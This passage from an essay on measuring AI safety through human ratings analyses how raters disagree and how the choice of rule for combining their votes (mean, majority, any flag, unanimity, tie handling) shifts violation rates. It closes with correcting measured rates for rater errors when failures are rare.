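The researchers also measured how far, on average, the three scores for a response were from their mean. This deviation was largest for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602), supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598) or supporting self-harm (0.566), and smallest for responses about ADHD (0.461). Scores of 5, 5 and 4 have a deviation of 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 have a deviation of 0.67, so the psychiatrists disagreed only somewhat more about the dangerous topics. The difference between suicide and ADHD has a p-value of 0.022, which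 is weak evidence given that ten topics allow 45 such comparisons.

The boundaries factor, which covers whether a response makes clear what an AI can and can't do, produced the widest split. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%). In an interview afterwards, C said they gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

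Jafari and colleagues identify three clinical philosophies from the interviews. A looks first for direct harm, B asks whether the person will go on to seek help, and C emphasises the user's culture and circumstances. They conclude that the disagreement is principled, that an average of the scores represents nobody's judgment, and that further discussion would mean asking someone to abandon a defensible philosophy.

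### Is the disagreement principled?

C described a rule for scoring the boundaries factor, and C's scores fit it, which is good evidence of a stable difference between the raters. But the difference may come partly from the rubric, which defines a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". That definition combines two faults, and a response that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits none of the five levels. Apparently C treated the missing disclaimer as decisive and A didn't. The researchers could have asked separately whether the response states that it comes from an AI, whether it oversteps, and whether an AI has to make that statement. The psychiatrists would probably agree on the first question, and any disagreement on the last would be a real difference in values.

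A constant difference in severity between raters can produce a negative alpha, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks for Jafari and colleagues' interpretation that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. Suppose one psychiatrist gives half the responses a 5 and the rest a 4, and another gives the first half a 3 and the rest a 2. They agree perfectly about which responses are better, yet alpha (treating the scores as ordinary numbers) is −0.60 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.11. The consistency ICC, which ignores constant differences, is 1. Publishing this figure for the study's psychiatrists would have shown how much of their disagreement came from constant differences in severity.

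Jafari and colleagues also point out that when A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases (163 of 170). But C gave a 2 to 89% of the other responses too, so the 96% mostly reflects how often C gave a 2 overall, and A's score is of very little use in predicting C's.

C gave the highest harm scores of the three raters. According to the paper, this means that C saw the most harm, which fits C's strictness elsewhere. In the published rubric, however, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C followed the rubric, C was the most lenient rater on harm, and the argument that C was strict across the board fails. If C used the scale backwards, some of the disagreement is a mistake. Someone could check this by asking C about a few of the responses.

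The ICC can also be low because the responses are too similar in quality. Suppose the differences between raters and their slips together have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the responses' quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the ICC is 1² / (1² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.67. If it has a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, the ICC is 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.25, even though the raters are just as careful. Average harm scores in the study were between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5, so the responses were probably bunched near the top of the scale. Adding some terrible responses would have raised the ICC without improving the psychiatrists' agreement on the others.

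Some of the disagreement may come from missing context. B said that the right response depends on the patient, and that another rater might imagine a different patient. The evaluator could test this by adding the user's age, history and support to each prompt. If the scores then converge, the psychiatrists had been imagining different patients.

Finally, three psychiatrists can't represent their profession. Only one person in the study holds each philosophy, so the philosophies can't be distinguished from personal habits. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof that needs replication. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) adds that the researchers polled over 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The poll makes it much less likely that the original three were unusual,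 but it doesn't explain why psychiatrists disagree.

In the same article, Jafari says that even 1,000 experts wouldn't give the ground truth if they disagreed. That is right if the evaluator wants a correct answer. But for an evaluator who wants to know what share of psychiatrists would object, an even split is the answer, and more experts make the estimate more precise.

I think the study shows a stable disagreement about disclaimers but leaves the causes open for most of the other factors. It can't show how much of the disagreement was noise, because each psychiatrist rated each response only once.

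### Asking the same rater twice

Repeat ratings, which can reveal slips in comparisons of two responses, also work for single responses. They measure rater noise, the part of a verdict that would change if the same person judged the response again with care. If slips are independent and e is again the chance of one:

self-disagreement rate r = 2e(1 − e), so e = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

A rater who changes 18% of their verdicts has a slip rate of e = 0.1. Two raters with this slip rate and identical opinions would also disagree 18% of the time. If different raters disagree 30% of the time, their stable opinions differ on (0.30 − 0.18) / (1 − 2 × 0.18) ≈ 19% of comparisons.

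*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) made a comparison of this kind with numerical scores. When annotators scored images again after five months, their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.788, compared with about 0.67 between different annotators. People agreed with themselves more than with others, but a good part of the difference between two annotators would have appeared even if one person had scored the images twice.

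The repeats should be far enough apart that raters don't remember their earlier answers, but if the gap is too long, their opinions may change. Repeats identify only random slips, because a rater can be consistently wrong. Someone who misread the task will probably misread it the same way next time, and a rater who doesn't know the methotrexate dose will miss the error both times.

Asking raters to review their reasons catches other mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a reason for each label. They later checked their own and each other's labels and reasons. They identified errors of their own in 37.6% of the 500 items and rejected a colleague's label in 51.6%. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose items that had divided earlier annotators. The gap between the figures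 is hard to interpret, because a colleague can spot a mistake the original annotator missed but can also reject a legitimate reading. Some variation remained after review. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that the four annotators had different habits, with one choosing "neither" more often than the rest.

### The disagreement deconvolution

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used repeat ratings to score classifiers against each person's primary label, the one that person would give most often if they judged the item many times without remembering earlier answers. Their main example was Jigsaw, a dataset of 1.8 million online comments that people had labeled toxic or not, with about 100,000 repeat ratings.

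1. *Estimate the slip rate.* Few people rated any one comment repeatedly, so the researchers pooled comments with similar levels of disagreement. Where 55–60% of raters had given the same label, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives e = 0.176.
2. *Adjust the votes.* If a share p of raters chose "toxic", the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is (p − e) / (1 − 2e), the same correction as for win rates. A 60–40 split becomes about 65–35. If the result is negative, it becomes zero.
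3. *Draw new labels.* For each comment, a program draws at least ten labels at random from the adjusted split.
4. *Score the classifier.* The program compares the classifier's single verdict on each comment with all of the drawn labels, using any ordinary measure.

The table gives the results for an imaginary classifier that always matches the majority, and for a real one. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. Precision is the share of its "toxic" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of toxic labels it catches.

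| Classifier | Measure | Scored against majority labels | Scored against primary labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always matches the majority | ROC AUC | 1.0 | 0.734 |
| | Precision | 1.0 | 0.774 |
| | Recall | 1.0 | 0.494 |
| Real model | ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| | Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 |
| | Recall | 0.827 | 0.499 |

The recall of 0.494 means that about half of all stable "toxic" opinions concerned comments that the majority had judged non-toxic. Slips explain little of the drop in ROC AUC. Without correcting for them, the imaginary classifier scored 0.697, so removing the estimated slips recovered only 0.037 of the 0.303 it had lost. On a dataset of web pages rated for adult content, the correction barely changed accuracy, from 79.1% to 79.5%.

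The estimates are rough. Gordon and colleagues tested them on comments that the same person had rated at least three times, taking that person's most common answer as their true primary label. The adjustment brought accuracy 27.4% closer to the correct figure and ROC AUC 35.5% closer, so most of the error remained.

For safety work, the main danger is in step 2, where the formula removes the minority completely if the slip rate is at least as large as the minority's share. If only the pharmacist, one rater in ten, flags the methotrexate answer and the slip rate e is 0.1, the adjusted share is zero and the correct warning is lost. Gordon and colleagues also offer a method for datasets without repeats, which predicts each person's label from people who vote similarly. They acknowledge that it handles outliers badly, which would include a lone pharmacist.

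*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) extends the idea by giving each annotator their own error rate, then using these rates to estimate the best performance any classifier could reach. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) examined a limitation that Gordon and colleagues had conceded, that a person may accept more than one answer. Their 225 participants judged imaginary classifiers, three of which were right 73% of the time. Mistakes on items that people found hard to classify lowered participants' opinion of a classifier less than mistakes on easy ones.

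### A pilot to separate the causes

A small pilot before the main evaluation can separate the causes of disagreement. Kraus and Kroll recommend checking whether disagreements in the pilot come from the task design, mistakes or ambiguities in the guidelines, or personal judgment. The procedure below orders these questions so that the answers are easier to interpret.

The evaluator should first set aside some of the split responses as a comparison group and have them rated again without discussion or a new policy. Otherwise, a chance drop in disagreement can look like progress. Suppose three raters each mistakenly flag harmless responses 10% of the time, independently of one another. They will split on 27% of those responses. If the evaluator sends only the split ones back, the raters will split on just 27% of them the second time, even without discussion or a new policy.

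1. **Repeat items.** Raters judge some responses again after a week or more, mixed in with new ones. If they often change their verdicts, the task is producing slips, or the responses are too close to call. If their verdicts hold, random slips aren't the main cause, but a consistent misreading still could be.

2. **Record reasons.** Before anyone talks, each rater writes down what they objected to, which rule they applied and what they assumed about the user. It helps to divide the verdict into smaller questions, in the spirit of Levi, Rappoport and Shenhav (2022), in *A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement*, who analyse disagreement separately at each level of a judgment. If raters differ on a fact, such as the correct dose, the evaluator supplies it and asks again. A changed verdict points to missing expertise or context. If the verdict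 stays the same, the policy or the rater's values are more likely causes.

3. **Discuss the splits.** Raters compare reasons and then vote again in private. A rater who changes their verdict and can name the sentence they overlooked has probably corrected a mistake. A rater who changes it without a new reason may just be going along with the group. If nobody changes, the raters have probably found a gap in the policy or a difference in values.

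4. **Revise the policy.** Whoever is responsible for the policy writes a rule for the disputed cases. If they quickly agree on what they had meant, the old wording was the problem. If they argue about what to allow, they have the same disagreement as the raters, and somebody has to make the choice openly.

5. **Rate again.** The old raters and some new ones, who weren't in the discussion, apply the revised policy to new responses. If both groups agree more than before, the new wording works. If only the old raters do, they have learned something that isn't in the policy, or they have learned to conform. If neither group does, the policy is still unclear or raters are putting their own values ahead of it.

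Perfect agreement shouldn't be the goal of the last step. Zhao and colleagues gave their raters the exact rule, and the raters still matched the intended label only 72.6% of the time on responses written to be close to the policy's limits.

The risk that raters will conform to one another is greatest in step 3. Jafari and colleagues kept their calibration session to 90 minutes partly because longer discussion might have led the psychiatrists to adopt a shared view, so that their ratings measured the group's opinion instead of three independent ones. Suggestions from software may have a similar effect. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people labeling video with AI-generated suggestions, measures disagreement about when an event starts and ends separately from disagreement about what the event is. The separate measures distinguish agreement on timing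 conventions from agreement on interpretation.

An evaluator can make a similar distinction in step 5 by asking raters both "Does this response break the rule?" and "Do you personally find it acceptable?" Suppose 40% of raters flagged the lock-picking answer before the pilot, and afterwards everyone agrees it breaks no rule but 40% still find it unacceptable. The new policy has then brought the labels into agreement without changing raters' opinions. If instead only 5% of the raters who attended the discussion find the answer unacceptable, compared with 40% of newcomers, the discussion changed people's opinions, or at least what they were willing to say. In that case the evaluator should use the votes from before the discussion to estimate how many people object.

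## Turning votes into a violation rate

A pilot can clear up misread tasks and vague rating rules, but raters will still disagree on some responses, and the evaluator has to combine their votes into a single violation rate. The aggregation rule can change that rate severalfold. In the worked example below, three raters judge each of 1,000 responses, and the rate is 2.0%, 4.9%, 6.8% or 13.6%, depending on the rule.

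### Four rules and their formulas

Suppose an evaluator draws K raters at random from the population, and they vote independently on a response with flag probability p. Under each rule, the response adds the following expected amount to the count of violations:

- Mean vote (count the share of raters who flag the response): p.
- Majority (count one violation if more than half flag it): the sum of C(K, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(K − j) over every j greater than K/2, where C(K, j) is the number of ways to pick j raters out of K. For three raters, this comes to 3p² − 2p³.
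- Any flag (count one violation if at least one rater flags it): 1 − (1 − p)^K.
- Unanimity (count one violation only if all of them flag it): p^K.

The expected violation rate is the average of these amounts over all responses.

All four rules give the same result with a single rater, but only the mean's expected rate stays the same as the number of raters, K, grows. Each vote has an expected value of p, so the average of any number of votes does too. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same fact for choices between two responses and notes that extra raters only shrink the variance, in proportion to 1/K. Adding raters raises the expected rate under the any-flag rule, because any of them might flag the response, and lowers it under unanimity, because any of them might dissent. Under the majority rule, larger panels move the expected rate towards zero for responses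 with p below 0.5 and towards one for responses with p above 0.5.

Unlike the mean, the other three formulas require independent votes. If raters miss the same violations, a panel of three behaves more like a single rater, and the any-flag and unanimity rates move closer together.

Under the any-flag rule, a response that each rater has probability p of flagging is more likely than not to count as a violation once p exceeds 1 − 0.5^(1/K), where K is the number of raters. This cutoff is 0.21 for three raters, 0.13 for five and 0.07 for ten. An evaluator who hires more raters to get a better measurement is therefore also adopting a stricter definition of "unsafe".

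### The same 1,000 responses under each rule

Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses. Almost everyone accepts 900 of them (p = 0.02), 80 are borderline (p = 0.4), and 20 are plainly bad (p = 0.9). With three raters per response, the expected numbers of violations are:

| Responses | Mean | Majority | Any flag | Unanimity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 with p = 0.02 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 52.9 | 0.0 |
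| 80 with p = 0.4 | 32.0 | 28.2 | 62.7 | 5.1 |
| 20 with p = 0.9 | 18.0 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 14.6 |
| Total | 68.0 | 48.7 | 135.6 | 19.7 |
| Violation rate | 6.8% | 4.9% | 13.6% | 2.0% |

The 20 bad responses add similar amounts to the violation rate under every rule. Most of the difference between rules comes from the borderline responses and from the rare flags on the 900 responses that nearly everyone accepts.

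The rates change as the panel grows:

| Raters per response | Mean | Majority | Any flag | Unanimity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 4.9% | 13.6% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 4.5% | 18.0% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 3.3–4.9%, depending on ties | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Very many | 6.8% | 2.0% | 100% | 0% |

The any-flag rate nearly doubles between three raters and ten, mostly because more of the 900 acceptable responses are counted as violations (53 with three raters and 165 with ten). This makes the rate a poor measure of how often the model fails, but the any-flag rule is useful for finding responses to send to a specialist. If one adult in ten would recognise the wrong methotrexate dose, a panel of three has a 27% chance of catching it and a panel of ten has a 65% chance.

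The majority rate falls as the panel grows, almost entirely because of the 80 borderline responses. They account for 28 violations with three raters, 25 with five and none with a very large panel, which leaves only the 20 bad responses. Under the majority definition, 20 is the correct count, and a three-person panel overstates it by a factor of more than two.

However, if the borderline responses are dangerous and most people fail to notice, taking the majority vote of a larger panel makes the evaluation worse. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this effect in an image-labeling experiment where only 10% of the images were positive cases and individuals missed more than half of them. The crowd's miss rate rose as more judgments were combined per image, up to seven. In most other conditions, where individuals were usually right, larger crowds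 produced fewer misses and fewer false positives.

A majority vote can also hide a pattern in who objects. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* found that the rules inferred for most demographic groups marked as unsafe some conversations that the majority had called safe. It suggests adding each group's distinctive rules to the majority's, so that a conversation counts as unsafe if any group's rules mark it as unsafe. This has the same weakness as the any-flag rule, because adding groups can raise the number of conversations counted as unsafe but never lower it.

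### When the rule changes which model looks safer

The choice of rule matters even when an evaluator only wants to compare models and applies the same rule to both. Suppose 5% of model A's responses have p = 0.9, 20% of model B's have p = 0.4, and no rater would flag the rest.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Lower rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, any number of raters | 4.5% | 8.0% | A |
| Majority of 3 | 4.9% | 7.0% | A |
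| Majority of 9 | 5.0% | 5.3% | A |
| Majority of 11 | 5.0% | 4.9% | B |
| Majority of a very large panel | 5.0% | 0% | B |
| Any flag, 3 raters | 5.0% | 15.7% | A |
| Unanimity, 3 raters | 3.6% | 1.3% | B |

Model A always has the lower violation rate when votes are averaged. Under majority voting, B has the lower rate with eleven or more raters, although neither model has changed. At eleven raters, the gap is less than a tenth of a percentage point, far too small for an ordinary evaluation to detect. With 25 raters, B's rate falls to 3.1% and the reversal is much easier to detect.

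Someone who expects complaints from users should look at the mean, since a random reader would object to B's responses nearly twice as often as to A's. Someone who has promised not to release a model that says things most people consider unsafe should look at the large-panel majority. One in twenty of A's responses fits that description and none of B's do. (Three-person majorities are a bad guide to either question, as the counterexample from Resnick and colleagues illustrates.)

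Neither ranking shows which model is more dangerous. B's contested responses might be lock-picking advice that 40% of people dislike, or medical errors that only 40% recognise. A decision-maker should read some of the rated responses before using either number to choose a model.

### How much the rule has mattered in practice

In the human check of BabelSafe, ten raters judged each of 260 sampled responses. Individual votes matched the benchmark's label 72.6% of the time, while the majority vote matched it on 82.7% of the responses. Zhao and colleagues computed both figures from the same 2,600 votes, but people appear to reject more than a quarter of the labels by the first figure and about a sixth by the second.

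The majority matched the label less often than a simple calculation predicts. If every response had the same 72.6% chance of a matching vote, a majority of ten independent raters would match the label on about 89% of responses. The mismatched votes were probably concentrated on certain responses, where raters split evenly or mostly rejected the label. Adding raters wouldn't necessarily make the majority match the label on those responses.

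A second example comes from machine judges working on another subject. Brackin (2026), in *Privacy Washing*, used three language models to look for contradictions in companies' privacy policies, such as a promise not to sell data followed by a description of sharing it with advertisers. The models judged 293 pairs of statements from policies collected in 2026. The published rates for each judge imply that 233 pairs received no votes for "contradiction", 27 received one, 21 received two and 12 received three. The share of contradictions was therefore:

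- 11.9% by the mean
- 11.3% by majority
- 20.5% by any flag
- 4.1% by unanimity

A later check of the statements removed one of the 33 majority findings, leaving 32 contradictions at 15 companies by majority, compared with 12 at 8 companies by unanimity. In an older set of policies, from 2015, the counts were 79 by majority and 49 by unanimity. Brackin describes the gap between the two rules' results as wider than the study's confidence intervals, which seems overstated. Switching from unanimity to majority raises the share of companies with a contradiction from 6.5% to 12.2%, while the interval around the higher figure runs from 7.0% to 19.3%. Even so, the choice of rule, which many papers mention only briefly, nearly doubled the number of companies with a contradiction.

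The judges also differed in severity. Google's model called 6.5% of pairs contradictions, Anthropic's 13.0% and OpenAI's 16.4%, and Google's model was the only one to disagree in 16 of the 33 majority findings. When the same panel judges everything, a unanimity rate can't be higher than the most lenient judge's rate, and an any-flag rate can't be lower than the harshest judge's. One unusual judge can therefore change either rate a lot. Taking the mean gives each judge on a three-member panel only a third of the weight.

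### Rules that come before the vote count

Some aggregation happens within a single rater's answers. In the DICES-350 dataset, a rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any of the 16 safety questions. This is an any-flag rule applied to questions instead of people. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to each question 0.5% of the time, independently across questions, would call 7.7% of safe conversations unsafe.

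Aroyo and colleagues also let raters answer "unsure", so the evaluator must decide how to count those ratings. Suppose 30% of ratings are "unsafe", 10% are "unsure" and the rest are "safe". The share of unsafe ratings is 30% if "unsure" counts as safe, about 33% if the evaluator drops the "unsure" ratings, and 40% if "unsure" counts as unsafe.

Numerical scores need a cutoff to become flags. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared automated evaluators on 1,040 responses to prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. With one evaluator's scores from 1 to 5, a cutoff of 3 gave a violation rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. On another evaluator's scale from 0 to 10, moving the cutoff barely changed the violation rate because the scores clustered at the two ends.

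### Ties

With an even number of raters, a majority rule needs a way to handle ties. In the 1,000-response example with ten raters, about 16 responses would split five to five, almost all of them borderline. The majority rate is then:

| Treatment of ties | Violation rate |
| --- | --- |
| Count as safe | 3.3% |
| Drop the response | 3.4% |
| Count as half a violation | 4.1% |
| Count as a violation | 4.9% |

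Counting a tie as half a violation gives the same expected rate as a panel with one fewer rater, so it is the most neutral choice. A cautious evaluator might instead count ties as violations, which is reasonable if they announce it in advance.

An odd number of raters prevents ties only when there are two possible answers and every rater gives one. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels for how a model had responded, and 5 of 225 items had no majority. The researchers left those items out of one score, but there were too few to have changed it much.

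The handling of ties sometimes changes the result. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of how people and models answer questions about pictures, matched each model to the human viewing condition it most resembled. Only about 6% of the human majorities were ties. Eight models of one type matched a particular condition whether ties counted as correct or incorrect, but only five did when ties were excluded.

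Pairwise preferences have ties as well. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that the median tie rate between two models was 11.4%, and 21.1% for closely matched ones. Dropping ties exaggerates the winner's lead. If A wins 45 comparisons, B wins 35 and 20 are ties, A's win rate is 56% if the ties are dropped and 55% if each side gets half of them.

Losing the votes that reject both responses is worse for measuring safety. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses human comparisons in which 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Keeping only the votes with a winner would discard more than a third of the data, including every case in which the voter thought both models had failed.

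### Discarding disputed responses

Some evaluators go further and keep only the responses on which all raters agree. They do this to remove unreliable labels, but it also removes a larger share of the unsafe responses than of the safe ones.

In the 1,000-response example, a panel of three would split on about 116 responses. Discarding them removes 6% of the 900 acceptable responses, 72% of the borderline ones and 27% of the bad ones. Of the 884 that remain, 19.7 are unanimous violations, so the rate is 2.2%. It would be 1.5% with five raters and 0.9% with ten. Adding raters makes the model look safer because each additional rater is more likely to dissent on a bad response than on an acceptable one. In this population, the rate would approach zero as the panel grew.

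Excluding disputed responses can also raise the violation rate. Suppose all three raters flag 10 of 100 responses, only one rater flags each of another 30, and nobody flags the other 60. The violation rate by majority vote is 10%. Without the 30 disputed responses, it is 10 out of 70, or 14.3%.

Discarding disputed responses can distort the rate just as much in real data. All eight evaluators in *What Counts as Attack Success?* passed 918 of the 1,040 responses, all eight flagged 10, and they split on the other 112. Human labels marked 48 responses as successful attacks, a rate of 4.6%, and 39 of those were among the disputed 112. Discarding the disputed responses and applying the human labels to the rest would have given a rate of 9 out of 928, or 1.0%.

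Disputed items also tend to be harder to classify. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that programs for detecting offensive language did much worse on comments that annotators disagreed on, so a test without such comments overstates how well the programs work. The BabelSafe team kept an item only if at least four of five language models gave it the same label. Training or testing a filter on the benchmark therefore covers fewer of the cases on which those models disagreed.

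The damage from discarding disputed items depends on how many are discarded. The safety benchmark *LPS-Bench* (2026) tested its automated evaluator only on the 210 of 216 agent logs where two human annotators agreed. Even if the evaluator got all six missing logs wrong, its accuracy would fall by less than three percentage points. But in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five human judges agreed on only about 25% of items, so keeping only unanimous items would have discarded about three-quarters of the data.

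An evaluator can reasonably exclude a response for reasons that don't depend on the votes, such as a broken file or text in a language the raters can't read. These reasons can be written down before rating begins. When raters only disagree about whether responses are violations, the evaluator can calculate a range for the violation rate by counting all disputed responses first as safe and then as violations. In the 1,000-response example, the range is 2.0% to 13.6%, which are the unanimity and any-flag rates.

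### Publishing the votes

Nobody has to accept the evaluator's rule if the report includes the distribution of votes. For the 1,000-response example, the expected distribution with three raters takes up one small table:

| Raters who flagged the response | Responses |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 864 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 29 |
| 3 | 20 |

A reader can recompute all the rates from these four numbers:

- Mean: (87 × 1 + 29 × 2 + 20 × 3) / 3,000 = 6.8%
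- Majority: (29 + 20) / 1,000 = 4.9%
- Any flag: (87 + 29 + 20) / 1,000 = 13.6%
- Unanimity: 20 / 1,000 = 2.0%
- Unanimous responses only: 20 / (864 + 20) = 2.3% (2.2% before rounding the counts)

The table can also be used to estimate the any-flag rate for a smaller panel. If two of the three raters had been chosen at random to judge each response, a response flagged by only one rater would still have been flagged two times out of three. The expected any-flag rate for two raters is therefore (87 × 2/3 + 29 + 20) / 1,000 = 10.7%. Readers can use the same method to compare a five-rater evaluation with a three-rater one, by calculating the rate expected if only three of the five raters had judged each response.

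Inferring the groups from the votes requires assumptions. Of the 87 responses with one flag, about 52 come from the group that nearly everyone accepts and about 35 from the borderline group. Three votes aren't enough to tell which group each of these responses belongs to, but more raters would tend to separate the groups.

The table has to give the number of flags as well as the degree of agreement. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, reports that three annotators were unanimous on 70 of 84 agent actions in its safety check and split two to one on the other 14. With two labels, the any-flag rate minus the unanimity rate always equals the share of split votes, so the two rates differ by 14/84, or 16.7 percentage points. Readers can't calculate either rate from these counts because the total of 70 doesn't separate unanimous "safe" votes from unanimous "unsafe" votes. The benchmark does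 follow another good practice by storing the final labels separately from the individual votes when reviewers settle a disputed case.

The choice of rule affects the violation rate only through responses on which raters disagree. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), the three experts all agreed on 97.88% of response labels, so the rates from any two of the four rules could differ by at most 2.12 percentage points. A gap that large would be small for a model with a 30% violation rate but large for one with a 2% rate.

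If some responses have more raters than others, the evaluator should publish a separate distribution for each panel size and calculate the mean by averaging the votes within each response, then averaging across responses. Evaluators often send disputed responses to extra raters, so pooling all the votes gives those responses too much weight. Suppose nine responses get three votes each and no flags, while a tenth gets ten votes and five flags. The correct mean is (9 × 0 + 0.5) / 10 = 5%, but pooling gives 5/37, or 13.5%.

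Publishing every vote, with an anonymous code for each rater and the category of each response, is better still. Readers can then compare the raters' severity and reweight groups, which they can't do from the totals. If a full release would expose raters or dangerous text, the evaluator can still publish the votes with ID numbers in place of the responses.

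## Correcting for raters' mistakes when failures are rare

In the 1,000-response example, 18 of the 68 violations under the mean vote came from the 900 responses that almost everyone accepts. Those 18 flags belong in the violation rate if they were sincere objections. But if they were misclicks and misreadings, they raised the rate from 5.0% to 6.8%, and the evaluator should remove them.

Removing raters' mistakes makes sense only under the standard definition, where each response has a right answer that raters can miss. Under the graded definition, a sincere flag is never a mistake, though a slip still is.

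### From the true rate to the measured rate

Two numbers describe how well raters find the right answer. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that they flag, and specificity is the share of truly safe responses that they pass. Since every flag falls on either an unsafe response or a safe one,

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose raters have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which would be good for a difficult policy. They judge 10,000 responses from each of two models, one rater per response:

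| | True violations | Correct flags | False flags | Measured rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 5.85% |
| Model B | 200 (2%) | 180 | 490 | 6.70% |

Raters flag 90% of unsafe responses, but they also mistakenly flag 5% of safe ones. Model B fails twice as often as model A, but its measured failure rate is only 15% higher. About 85% of the flags on model A are mistakes, because it produces far more safe responses than unsafe ones.

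False flags matter much more here than missed violations. If raters caught every violation, model A's measured rate would rise only from 5.85% to 5.95%. If they instead made half as many false flags, it would fall to 3.4%. With these raters, the two kinds of mistake cancel out only when a third of all responses are unsafe, and below that the measured rate is too high.

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

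measured rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). For model A it gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 1%.

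The difference between two models' failure rates is easier to correct than either rate alone. If raters' error rates are the same for both models, most of the false flags cancel in the subtraction, and dividing the measured difference of 0.85 points by 0.85 gives the true difference of 1 point. An evaluator who wrongly believed that specificity was 0.96 would estimate failure rates of 2.2% and 3.1%, both badly off, but would still get the difference almost exactly right.

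This doesn't work if raters make more mistakes on one model's responses, perhaps because they are longer or full of jargon. If two models each fail 1% of the time, but raters' specificity is 95% for one and 94% for the other, the measured failure rates will differ by about one percentage point. The evaluator then has to estimate the raters' error rates separately for each model.

### How much a panel of three helps

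If three raters judge each response and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote removes most of the false flags. The chance that at least two of them flag a safe response is 3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³ = 0.725%, and the chance that at least two flag an unsafe one is 97.2%. Model A's measured rate falls to about 1.7% and model B's to about 2.7%. Both rates are still too high, but the difference between the models is clear.

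If the raters all make the same mistakes, using a panel doesn't correct them. Suppose the instructions lead all three raters to flag responses that quote a slur to explain it. They then flag the same safe responses that one rater would have flagged, and model A's measured failure rate stays at 5.85%.

Real panels probably fall somewhere in between. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They compared human reviewers' labels with labels that policy experts had settled. For one policy, the false positive rate (1 − specificity) was 1.9 points lower for a majority of three reviewers than for a single reviewer.

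Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, but the published differences allow a rough check. One language model had a false positive rate 2.7 points below the single reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7%. At that rate, if reviewers made mistakes independently, a majority vote would have cut the rate by 2.5 points, to 0.2%. It actually cut the rate by 1.9 points, leaving at least 0.8%, so the reviewers apparently shared some mistakes, though a small test set could also produce this gap by chance.

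### One violation in a thousand

On a large platform, violations can be much rarer than 1%. Dobi and colleagues consider a policy that 0.1% of views violate. If the labeler catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, the measured rate is 0.19%, which is 90% above the true rate, and about half of all flags are false. If the labeler caught only half of the violations, the measured rate would still be 50% too high. Their labeler, used at Pinterest, is a language model, but the arithmetic is the same for people, and few human raters have a specificity as high as 99.9%.

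For this reason, Pinterest tunes its labeler mainly to avoid false positives. It normally reports the uncorrected rate, but it applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or the labeler's bias approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. By the first test, model A's measured rate clearly needs correcting, since its raters' false positive rate of 5% is about 85% of the measured 5.85%.

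Dobi and colleagues add that the false positives are rarely harmless. Experts who review them usually find material close to the policy's limits, so an inflated rate still gives some information about what users saw. Pinterest counts these items as errors because its metric is meant to follow the written policy, but a company that wanted to know how often users see something unpleasant could reasonably include them.

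### Measuring the raters' error rates

The most direct way to estimate raters' sensitivity and specificity is to have experts decide the correct label for a random sample of the responses the raters judged. But if 1% of responses are violations, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten, and the estimate of sensitivity will be based on only those ten or so responses.

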